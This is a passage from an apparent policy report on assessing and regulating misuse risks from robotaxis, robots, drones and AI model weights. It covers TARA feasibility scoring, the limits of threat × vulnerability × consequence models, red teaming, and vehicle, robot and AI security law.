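Vehicle engineers use a more detailed method called threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. The international standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes it, and Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, set out its steps:

1. The engineers list the assets, such as the signing keys or the braking commands, and the damage that could follow if somebody compromised them.
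2. They identify threat scenarios, such as a forged braking command.
3. They rate the impact of the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They consider safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy.
4. They look for attack paths, the sequences of steps that could bring about each threat scenario.
5. They rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
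7. They decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes two ways engineers can search for attack paths. They can start with the threat and work back to the steps it would need, or start with known weaknesses and work out what attacks these could allow. Working back from the threat may reveal an attack that doesn't depend on any known weakness. Starting from the weaknesses makes better use of test results and vulnerability databases.

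The standard lets companies choose how to rate the feasibility of an attack. One of its examples adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a more difficult attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a study of how TARA deals with attacks on a car's chips, gives the same points as Unger and colleagues.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
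| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding a weakness and developing the attack. The window of opportunity reflects how easily and for how long the attacker can reach the target.

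The standard's example matrix then gives the risk value. As feasibility goes from very low to high, the value rises from 2 to 5 for a severe impact and from 1 to 4 for a major one. A negligible impact always gets 1. If several paths lead to the same threat, the engineers can use the rating of the most feasible one, assuming an attacker will find it.

The total depends heavily on who the engineers assume the attacker is. Breier and Hou scored a laboratory attack on the same kind of chip for four different attackers. The attack interferes with the chip while it checks its software. The first person to develop it would need months, and the total is 27, so feasibility is very low. For someone who repeats the published method on their own chip, the total is only 11, so feasibility is high. Feasibility is medium for a mechanic with the car in a workshop, and low for an outsider who has to remove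 and replace the part unnoticed.

The standard's two other example methods have the opposite problem. One rates feasibility only by whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, through local access or through physical access to the hardware. The other uses part of a common scoring system for software flaws. Breier and Hou showed that both always give a very low rating to an attack that requires physical access. Reading a key through an unlocked test socket, which anyone could do, therefore gets the same rating as extracting one from a well-tested protected chip.

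Some analysts propose that engineers assume an attacker who already knows the method, and not count a chip as resistant to attack until there is suitable evidence. This is sensible for a car that may stay on the road for more than a decade, because an attack that takes experts months today may be published as step-by-step instructions long before the car is scrapped. But it will overstate the risk from some attacks that nobody ever simplifies, and testing costs money, so these analysts require tests mainly where one success could affect other cars or defeat a control that many other controls depend on.

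TARA also has no factor for intent. An attack path can be highly feasible even if nobody wants to use it, so a feasibility rating is not a probability of attack. Because the method starts from an asset whose security somebody violates, it can easily miss a paying customer who puts a bomb in the boot without violating the car's security.

### A robotaxi, a copied program and a hired van

Analysts can use the same points to compare the takeover of one robotaxi, the reuse of copied driving software in a group's own vehicle, and an attack with an ordinary hired van. All the ratings below are illustrative. TARA was not designed for hired vans, so the last column uses its scale only for comparison.

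| Factor | Takeover | Reuse | Hired van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a month: 4 | over six months: 19 | up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | several experts: 8 | several experts: 8 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | restricted: 3 | strictly confidential: 11 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | difficult: 10 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **52** | **2** |
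| Feasibility | medium | very low | high |
| Safety impact | severe | severe | severe |
| **Risk value** | **4** | **2** | **5** |

Suppose the robotaxi company separates the wireless links from the driving controls more strictly, making the controls much harder for an attacker to reach. The window of opportunity for a takeover changes from moderate to difficult, which adds six points. The total rises to 25, feasibility falls to very low, and the risk value drops from 4 to 2. The other two columns stay the same.

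The size of that drop was partly luck, because the original total, 19, is the highest that still counts as medium. If the total had been 14, the same six points would have raised it only to 20, which counts as low, and the takeover's risk value would have been 3. The time estimate matters even more. If the engineers had thought the takeover would take up to six months, its total would have been 32 from the start, and the control would not have changed its risk value.

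With the control in place, takeover and reuse have the same risk value, although their totals are 25 and 52. "Very low" covers every total from 25 upwards, so the matrix gives a difficult attack the same rating as an almost hopeless one. Any scheme with only a few categories has this problem, including the smaller matrix that Righetti and Boulanin suggested for robotics research.

The result is quite different for someone responsible for protecting a crowd from vehicles in general. All three attacks then lead to the same threat, so the most feasible one, the van, sets the rating. The risk value stays at 5 after the robotaxi company adds its control, because the control reduces the risk from the company's own cars but barely hinders an attacker who can switch to a van.

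Under Breier and Hou's idea of path dominance, one attack dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. The van is easier than the takeover on four factors and equal on equipment, so it dominates the takeover of a single car if both would cause the same harm. A robotaxi company cannot remove this easier option because it does not control van hire.

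The fact that an attacker could use a van instead would be a poor reason for a self-driving car company to neglect security. One van cannot do as much damage as 100 cars taken over at once, and the company has a duty to prevent harm from its own cars, whatever other weapons are available.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk values from 1 to 5 cannot sensibly be added up, so analysts who want to compare total harm often use a formula:

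risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Security analysts can assess a misuse scenario by its threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The US Department of Homeland Security used this approach in several programmes, which the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined at the request of Congress.

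The formula works well for floods. The threat is the chance that a river reaches a certain flow in a given year, the vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the resulting damage. Analysts often have 50 to 100 years of river records, can model the levee, and can compare their predictions with real floods. Even so, the National Research Council noted that it is not unusual for a mature risk assessment to be uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more.

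When analysts estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, errors in the three estimates can multiply too. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

This example applies the formula to the three attacks, again with invented numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, threat here means the average number of attempts a year in one country.

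| Attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.01 | 30% | 20 | 0.060 |
| Reuse | 0.001 | 10% | 20 | 0.002 |
| Hired van | 0.2 | 50% | 10 | 1.000 |

The total is 1.062 expected deaths a year, and the van accounts for 94 percent of it. Suppose the company's control cuts a takeover's chance of success from 30 to 3 percent. If nothing else changes, the total falls to 1.008, so the control seems to save 0.054 lives a year.

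But attackers may notice that a takeover has become much harder and switch to vans. If they all do, van attempts rise from 0.2 to 0.21 a year and the total becomes 1.052 deaths a year. The control then saves 0.010 lives a year, less than a fifth of the first estimate. If a successful van attack killed more than 12 people on average, the switch would raise the total above its level before the control.

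Assuming that every attacker would switch to another method is extreme. Some would give up, and others might be detected while changing their plans. If half gave up, the control would save 0.035 lives a year. A group that wants the publicity of the first driverless attack would not see a human-driven van as a substitute.

Barriers around crowded places do better in this example because they also work against vans. If they halved the chance of success for all three attacks, expected deaths would fall to 0.531 a year, and attackers would gain nothing by switching vehicles. Attackers could still choose a place without barriers or use a different weapon, so the true reduction in deaths would probably be smaller. Barriers would also cost money in many places, while the robotaxi control might be a cheap change to one design.

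### When the attacker reads the ranking

In 2010, the National Research Council accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to organise information, but it called multiplying them "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Unlike floods, terrorists can choose weak targets and respond to defences, so the three numbers depend on one another. The Council also found that none of the Department of Homeland Security's methods, except those for natural disasters, were adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. The department may have improved its methods since.

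Louis Anthony Cox had made a similar criticism two years earlier in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He argued that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, and that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget.

Analysts can underestimate risk if they ignore the correlation between attacks and vulnerability. Suppose a fleet has a serious unrepaired flaw on one day in ten, and an attacker strikes on exactly those days and always succeeds. An analyst who multiplied the average chance of an attack (10 percent) by the average chance that the fleet is vulnerable (10 percent) would expect a successful attack on 1 percent of days, but the true figure is 10 percent.

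A defender of the formula could reply that the analyst should have measured vulnerability as the chance of success on days when somebody attacks, which is 100 percent and gives the right answer. The Council agreed that analysts can, in principle, estimate probabilities that take these links into account. It thought feedback was the harder problem, because changing the defences also changes what the attacker does.

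Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, gave examples of such feedback. In one, an attacker sees a defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, which seem too unlikely to work. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he saw it. In another, an attacker with no better information picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. A random list would be just as accurate, because the attacker would follow that too.

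Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender does not. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, A with a 30 percent chance of success and B with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect strongly against one attack, reducing deaths from it to 100,000, or moderately against both, reducing deaths from either to 200,000.

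If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, protecting against both A and B saves more lives on average than protecting only against B. Analysts can miss this if they put all the protection on B because it looks like the attacker's better choice. There is a 60 percent chance that B would work, in which case the attacker uses it. If B would not work, the attacker tries A, which has a 30 percent chance of working. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

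Brown and Cox find that the simple analysis gives the right decision, concentrating on B, when the attacker cannot learn much more about either attack. If the defender does not know what the attacker might learn, they recommend the protection with the least bad worst case. Here that means protecting against both attacks, because a successful attack then kills at most 200,000 people, compared with a million if the attacker strikes where there is no protection.

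Brown and Cox wrote partly in response to Ezell and colleagues, who had defended using ordinary probabilities. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, for terrorism as much as for floods, and that expected harm is a useful first indicator. Ezell also objected that small examples do not prove the alternatives would work for terrorism analysis on a realistic scale.

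One counterexample disproves the claim that the formula always gives good advice, but it does not show how often the advice is bad. The alternatives need information that defenders rarely have, such as what attackers want and what they can find out. A rough multiplication may be good enough to show that vans deserve more attention than stolen driving software. It is much less reliable for deciding how to divide money between two protections when attackers can see the result.

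Cox prefers to model the two sides' decisions in order. For each defence, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then picks the defence that leaves the least harm after that response. The comparison of the robotaxi control with the barriers was a small example of this. The National Research Council also recommended exploring such models. It was more hopeful about using a single model to compare ways of reducing risk than about combining terrorism and natural disasters in one score.

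### Estimating intent and uplift without a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a comparable group over a given time. Analysts have base rates for car theft and hired-van attacks, but not for terrorist attacks with robotaxis, so they have to estimate that threat from evidence about what terrorist groups want to do and are able to do.

That evidence varies widely in quality. The Islamic State's test of a remote-controlled car is strong evidence of interest, while the "concrete evidence" that Black cited but didn't describe is much weaker. Statements, purchases, recruitment and captured documents can help, but a group may claim weapons it doesn't have or hide its real ones.

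Analysts can use Bayes' rule to update an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose they think one group in 1,000 is working on a driverless attack, and then see a group make a purchase that is ten times as likely from such a group as from any other. The odds that this group is working on an attack rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 9 percent. If the second clue is only another newspaper report of the same purchase, the estimate should stay at about 1 percent.

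Much of the assessment depends on expert judgement. In 2010, the National Research Council found that the Department of Homeland Security's choice of terrorism experts depended partly on who was available. It recommended that analysts write down the experts' assumptions about intent and capability, record disagreements, and check later who was right. Such checks are slow when the events are rare, but analysts can also ask for forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a particular group will start using a new kind of drone within a year.

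Another response is to make decisions depend less on the threat estimate. For some security grants, the US agency FEMA cut the weight given to threat from 20 to 10 percent. This reduces the influence of confident guesses about attackers, but it may direct money to vulnerable places that nobody wants to attack.

Vivid scenarios have too much influence because analysts have no base rates to check them against. The Council warned that analysts could produce long lists of speculative attacks, adding uncertainty that can disrupt planning. Some imagination still seems justified, since an analyst who considers only past attacks will miss new ones. A reasonable compromise is to compare each exotic attack with an ordinary one, such as the hired van above, and ask whether the same control would help against both.

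Uplift depends on what else the group could do. In the numerical example, takeovers account for 0.060 expected deaths a year. But if takeovers became impossible and all the attackers switched to vans, expected deaths would fall by only 0.010 a year. The uplift is therefore 0.010, and an analyst who reported 0.060 would overstate it sixfold.

Researchers can't run a controlled trial of terrorism, but they could safely make the kind of comparison that the GAO's chatbot test lacked by giving volunteers a harmless task. The results would have limits, because a real group may have more time, less equipment or a greater fear of arrest.

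### What red teams add

A red team is a group of experts who try to defeat a system's defences with the owner's permission. Its work mainly provides evidence about how vulnerable the system is. If the team takes over the system, it proves that such an attack is possible and shows roughly how much time, skill and equipment the attack needed. Engineers can then replace some of the guesses in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) with measurements.

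Red teams can also find easier paths that the designers overlooked. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved a mechanism that manufacturers or mechanics use, such as a test socket or the update system, and only four targeted the encryption calculations. The ten are not a random sample, but they suggest that a company could waste money strengthening its encryption while leaving a service socket open.

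Testing also shows whether defences that look good in a design document work in practice. Breier and Hou mention an error check that was meant to protect an encryption chip but proved ineffective when researchers tested it with a laser. For the most serious hardware attacks, Breier and Hou would accept only results from components like those in production cars, with a report that the engineers can review.

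A red team's failure is weaker evidence than its success. If a team makes ten independent attempts and all of them fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same people tend to try similar things, so the uncertainty is usually greater. A team with two weeks and a fixed budget may also miss what a patient attacker would find in a year.

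The test results can affect whether someone attacks. In a version of Brown and Cox's example that allows research into both attacks, the attacker has a 28 percent chance of learning that neither would work and giving up. A company might therefore deter some attackers by publishing credible evidence that its controls work. It would have to leave out details that would help other attackers, and it could not publish a failed test this way until it had fixed the problem.

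Red teams cannot measure intent, since their members attack only when asked to. The National Research Council welcomed the department's use of red teams to bring more imagination into its assessments, but wanted a systematic way to include the teams' ideas in the department's models. In the comparison above, if a red team took over the robotaxi despite the new control, with no more than the original 19 points of effort, the engineers would have to raise the takeover's risk value from 2 back to 4.

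## What do laws and standards require, and what do they leave open?

The strictest rules apply to carmakers, who in much of the world must show that their vehicles can resist hacking before selling them. Robot makers will face somewhat similar rules in the EU from 2027, and the largest developers of general-purpose models already have to explain how they protect their weights. Very little of this law affects a customer who hires a machine for an attack, or a group that puts free software on a drone it built itself.

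### What a carmaker must do

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025), which covers vehicle cybersecurity, requires a carmaker to get a certificate from an approval authority that it has sound procedures for finding risks, testing its vehicles and responding to attacks. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The carmaker also needs approval for each type of vehicle. To get it, the company must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, for example with the TARA procedure, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protections. The authority then tests a vehicle itself.

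These duties continue until the last vehicle of that type is out of use. The maker has to monitor its vehicles for attacks, keep data that would help investigators, and report to the authority at least once a year. It must deal with serious threats within a "reasonable timeframe", which the Regulation does not define. An authority can withdraw approval from a maker that fails to comply. The Regulation does not require anyone to publish the yearly reports, so the authorities may know of attempted hijackings that the public does not.

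An annex lists threats that every maker must consider, including stolen signing keys, dishonest staff with access to servers, and people who extract proprietary software from a vehicle. The last is closest to the theft of driving software, but the engineers accused of stealing from Google and Apple copied files from company systems, not from cars. The annex's entries on servers cover those that support vehicles already on the road. A maker must also consider "any other relevant risk", which might include risks to its development servers, but Apple never sold a car and so would not have needed approval.

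The Regulation binds only countries that choose to apply it. Fifty-eight parties applied it in June 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement under which it was made.

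UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates, took effect in January 2021 for parties including the EU, Japan and Australia (United Nations, 2021). Makers must protect update packages against tampering and ensure that a failed over-the-air update leaves the vehicle in a safe state, according to the software company itemis. *UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021) also requires makers to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it passed its tests. The Regulation governs how makers carry out updates but does not prescribe a particular design such as Uptane.

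Many robotaxis are ordinary cars that another company has modified, so the original approval may no longer hold. Under draft guidance, a modified vehicle would need a new approval unless the company gives clear evidence that the old one remains valid. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a vote on an amended version is due in March 2027.

### The company that runs the taxis

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a taxi company that buys driverless cars is a customer, so this requirement doesn't cover it. An intruder on the taxi company's computers could send the cars commands that appear genuine. Britain raised this problem in April 2026 and proposed that carmakers tell operators which security controls their workstations need, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible UN working group concluded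 in June that the proposal needed more work, and that the group did not discuss the proposal at its September meeting.

The proposal would be fairly quick to adopt, since it mainly adds to an existing annex. But a carmaker cannot easily check what happens in a customer's office, and an operator with cars from three makers might receive three sets of instructions. Licensing the operator directly would avoid both problems.

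Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle has no human who could take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and much will depend on the detailed regulations.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules requiring a driverless system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Its maker must have an audited safety management system, monitor the vehicles in service and record safety data. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected start date as about a month later. But Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. According to a United Nations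 treaty notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes the parallel version, a global technical regulation, which suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Those countries still have to write it into national law. The draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would separately define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without these definitions, it may be unclear how duties differ between a worker who gives guidance to a stuck car and one who can move it.

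### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal standard covers cybersecurity. The road safety agency, NHTSA, publishes voluntary guidance and can order a recall if a flaw makes vehicles unsafe. The American system therefore relies more on responding to flaws after they are found, as with the Jeeps in 2015, than on checking for them in advance.

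Congress is considering a national law for driverless vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act. A House panel approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026, and its sponsor, Bob Latta, said there was no federal framework, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026) reported that a draft would have required manufacturers to write a detailed "safety case" and report serious crashes and quarterly mileage to a national database. A database limited to crashes and mileage would not record a break-in that the company stopped in time.

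The bill would also override state laws that restrict driverless vehicles. Its supporters want one set of rules for the whole country. An association of small-business truckers opposed it in March, partly over cybersecurity and the lack of independent checks, according to FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road*. The bill was then still in committee, and Congress had failed to pass versions from 2017 and 2021.

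In July the administration was developing its own requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In June it had proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Without a pedal, a passenger in a hijacked car would depend on an emergency button or remote staff to stop it.

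The Connected Vehicle Rule, the one federal rule that deals directly with the security of vehicle software, is about foreign governments. From model year 2027, it bans certain Chinese and Russian software for communications and automated driving (Power Progress, *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule*, 2026). Polestar, a Chinese-owned brand, will no longer be able to sell its cars in the United States. Ford asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, June 2026; Bea, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, 2026). The Connected Vehicle Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further (Abbott, *Connected Vehicle Security Act bill seeks to ban use of technologies*, 2026). Proposed legislation would also limit Chinese ownership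 of carmakers (Yu, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, 2026).

The rule could help against terrorists if a hostile state would otherwise have given them its access. It does little about ordinary flaws, such as those that exposed Kia and Subaru cars through the companies' own websites. It also allows carmakers to keep Chinese-written code if a non-Chinese company took ownership of it before 17 March 2026, according to Jacobs, in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*. A change of owner does not remove flaws. But the rule has forced carmakers to find out who wrote their software, which many did not know. This should make later repairs easier.

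### Robots, drones and their makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, including robots and ordinary drones. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Cars already subject to Regulation 155 are exempt, as IGARR's *EU* (2025) explains. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates for the product's expected period of use. That period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The Act also covers cloud services that a product needs to work, such as those that contained the worst flaws in Shark and DJI vacuums.

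The Act's reporting duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The duty also covers products sold before the Act's main duties apply.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, adds safety duties for robot makers. A robot's control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the robot must keep evidence of changes to its safety software. The Regulation excludes aircraft, so it does not cover drones.

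The main drone rules deal with identification. In the United States, most drones that need registration must broadcast an identifier and the positions of the aircraft and its controller or take-off point. The EU has similar rules for most new drones with an official class label. Police can use the signal to find a careless pilot, but an attacker can fly a drone that doesn't broadcast. The rules still help somewhat against attackers, because officers at a stadium can quickly identify the drones that comply and concentrate on the others.

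Broadcasting reduces pilots' privacy, since anyone nearby with a suitable phone may be able to see where they are standing. A drone racer challenged the American rule on this ground, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022. Pilots have less privacy in public than at home, but an angry stranger could still use the signal to find them.

### What the Security Council requires of states

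Security Council Resolution 2370, adopted in August 2017, aims to keep weapons from terrorists and mentions drones and their components. Its strongest part restates a duty from Resolution 1373 of 2001, which requires all states not to support terrorists and to eliminate the supply of weapons to them. Most of the rest urges or encourages states to cooperate, share information and strengthen their laws.

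In December 2023 the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on terrorist use of drones. They recommend measures such as risk assessments, regulation and cooperation with manufacturers, but are explicitly non-binding. Neither document places duties directly on companies.

It is unclear whether the duty to eliminate the supply of weapons covers software. A state that knowingly gave a terrorist group guidance software for an armed drone would almost certainly violate the ban on supporting such groups. The case is much weaker against a state that merely lets its citizens publish a general-purpose autopilot.

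### Protecting model weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a company with modest protections could comply by describing them honestly.

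SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a group copied a model in January and used it in an attack in June, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision until people had been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also relies on published safety frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

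The EU goes further with its AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware that stores them. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains one way to comply. Developers that sign it must set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and outside non-state attackers, the groups most relevant to this report. They must also report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

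The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model if somebody has already published a more capable one. The exemption is reasonable, but each new open-weight release can remove the duty to protect older private models.

The American states could require a specific standard, such as RAND's level 3. That would let outsiders compare companies and stop a developer from meeting the law with a weak plan. But a fixed standard could quickly become outdated, and proving compliance in public might help attackers. If the law covered smaller developers, the cost could push university laboratories out of research on large models. Requiring a confidential report of every confirmed theft would have fewer drawbacks, since it would cost almost nothing unless a theft occurred.

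### A second-hand robot without updates

Suppose a French security firm buys a four-legged robot in January 2028, and its maker supports it for the minimum five years. The firm sells it to a private buyer in 2034. A year later, a researcher finds a flaw that gives anyone nearby full control of the robot.

The Cyber Resilience Act would not require the maker to fix the flaw. The firm could still install old updates, because the maker must keep each one available for at least ten years, but none of them would fix the new flaw. If the firm had bought the robot in 2026, the maker would not even have had the five-year duty. Regulation 155 would still require a carmaker in the same position to monitor and respond to threats.

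Lawmakers could require robot makers to support every machine until it is scrapped. This would make owners safer and give makers a reason to design software that is cheap to maintain. But the cost per robot would depend heavily on sales. If a small security team costs €500,000 a year (an invented figure), support costs €10 a year per robot for a model with 50,000 in use, but €1,000 for one with 500. Small makers might leave the market, and a bankrupt maker could not provide updates even if the law required them.

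Makers could also let someone else take over the repairs. The Act encourages makers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, but does not compel them. Released code would help researchers and repairers, but also attackers looking for flaws. Publishing the signing key as well would expose every robot of that model to malicious updates. A maker could instead let an owner who is physically present install a new key, but that would make it easier for a malicious owner to alter the robot, as the buyer of the fictional SweepBot presumably did.

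A cheaper measure would be to require a switch that turns off the robot's wireless connections while leaving the robot usable by cable. Many owners would never use the switch, and a robot that depends on the maker's servers would lose functions while disconnected. But the switch would give a careful second-hand buyer some protection without anyone having to maintain old software for decades.

### Autopilot software that anyone can download

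Volunteers who publish an autopilot without making money from it are largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Organisations that support open-source projects used in commercial products have lighter duties, such as having a security policy, and do not face the Act's fines. A company that sells a drone containing the autopilot is responsible for the whole product. When a group downloads the same software for its own drone, no manufacturer oversees that use, and criminal law applies only to what the group does or plans.

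American and European export controls generally exempt software that is already public, so they do not fill this gap either. A law could require developers to check who downloads autopilot software, much as proposals for responsible robotics research would require for the riskiest work. These checks might deter some beginners and leave records for investigators.

It would also burden students, farmers and rescue teams, while the people it was meant to stop could get a copy from a friend or a foreign website. Many developers would struggle to run identity checks and might stop publishing. Security could also suffer, since outside researchers find flaws in open code. For existing autopilots, the gap is probably better left open.

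There is a stronger case for controlling future software that finds and attacks people without a pilot, because few groups have that ability now and crop spraying doesn't require it. But similar software can follow a lost hiker or a cyclist making a video, so a regulator would need to define the dangerous version narrowly, and developers would need a way to appeal.

### A driverless taxi under a false name

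If an attacker orders a driverless taxi with a stolen credit card and leaves a bomb in it, the card fraud and the attack are crimes, but the cybersecurity rules hardly apply because nobody has interfered with the car. Regulation 155 lists identity fraud as a threat, such as a user showing a false identity to a toll system or the manufacturer's servers, but classes it as manipulation of vehicle data. The Regulation also puts no duties on taxi operators.

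Britain could attach identity checks to its operators' licences, although the 2024 Act does not require them. But European and British data protection law allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose, and requires it to delete the data when that need ends. An operator that copied every passenger's passport as a precaution could therefore have trouble justifying the practice.

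Van-hire companies check driving licences, and supporters of a legal duty to check customers' identity can cite this as a precedent. But the companies do so largely because the customer will drive, and people have long taken taxis and buses without showing a document. Even with a check, an attacker could use a willing accomplice's identity or choose another vehicle. A check that wrongly rejected 1 percent of a million customers would also deny the service to 10,000 people, many of whom would probably have old photographs or foreign documents.

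A narrower law could require operators to have someone available at all hours to answer the police, and to preserve a trip's records as soon as the police ask. It would not require operators to collect any new information about passengers. In the San Francisco burglary, it would have helped only if the police had asked before Waymo's interior footage was gone.
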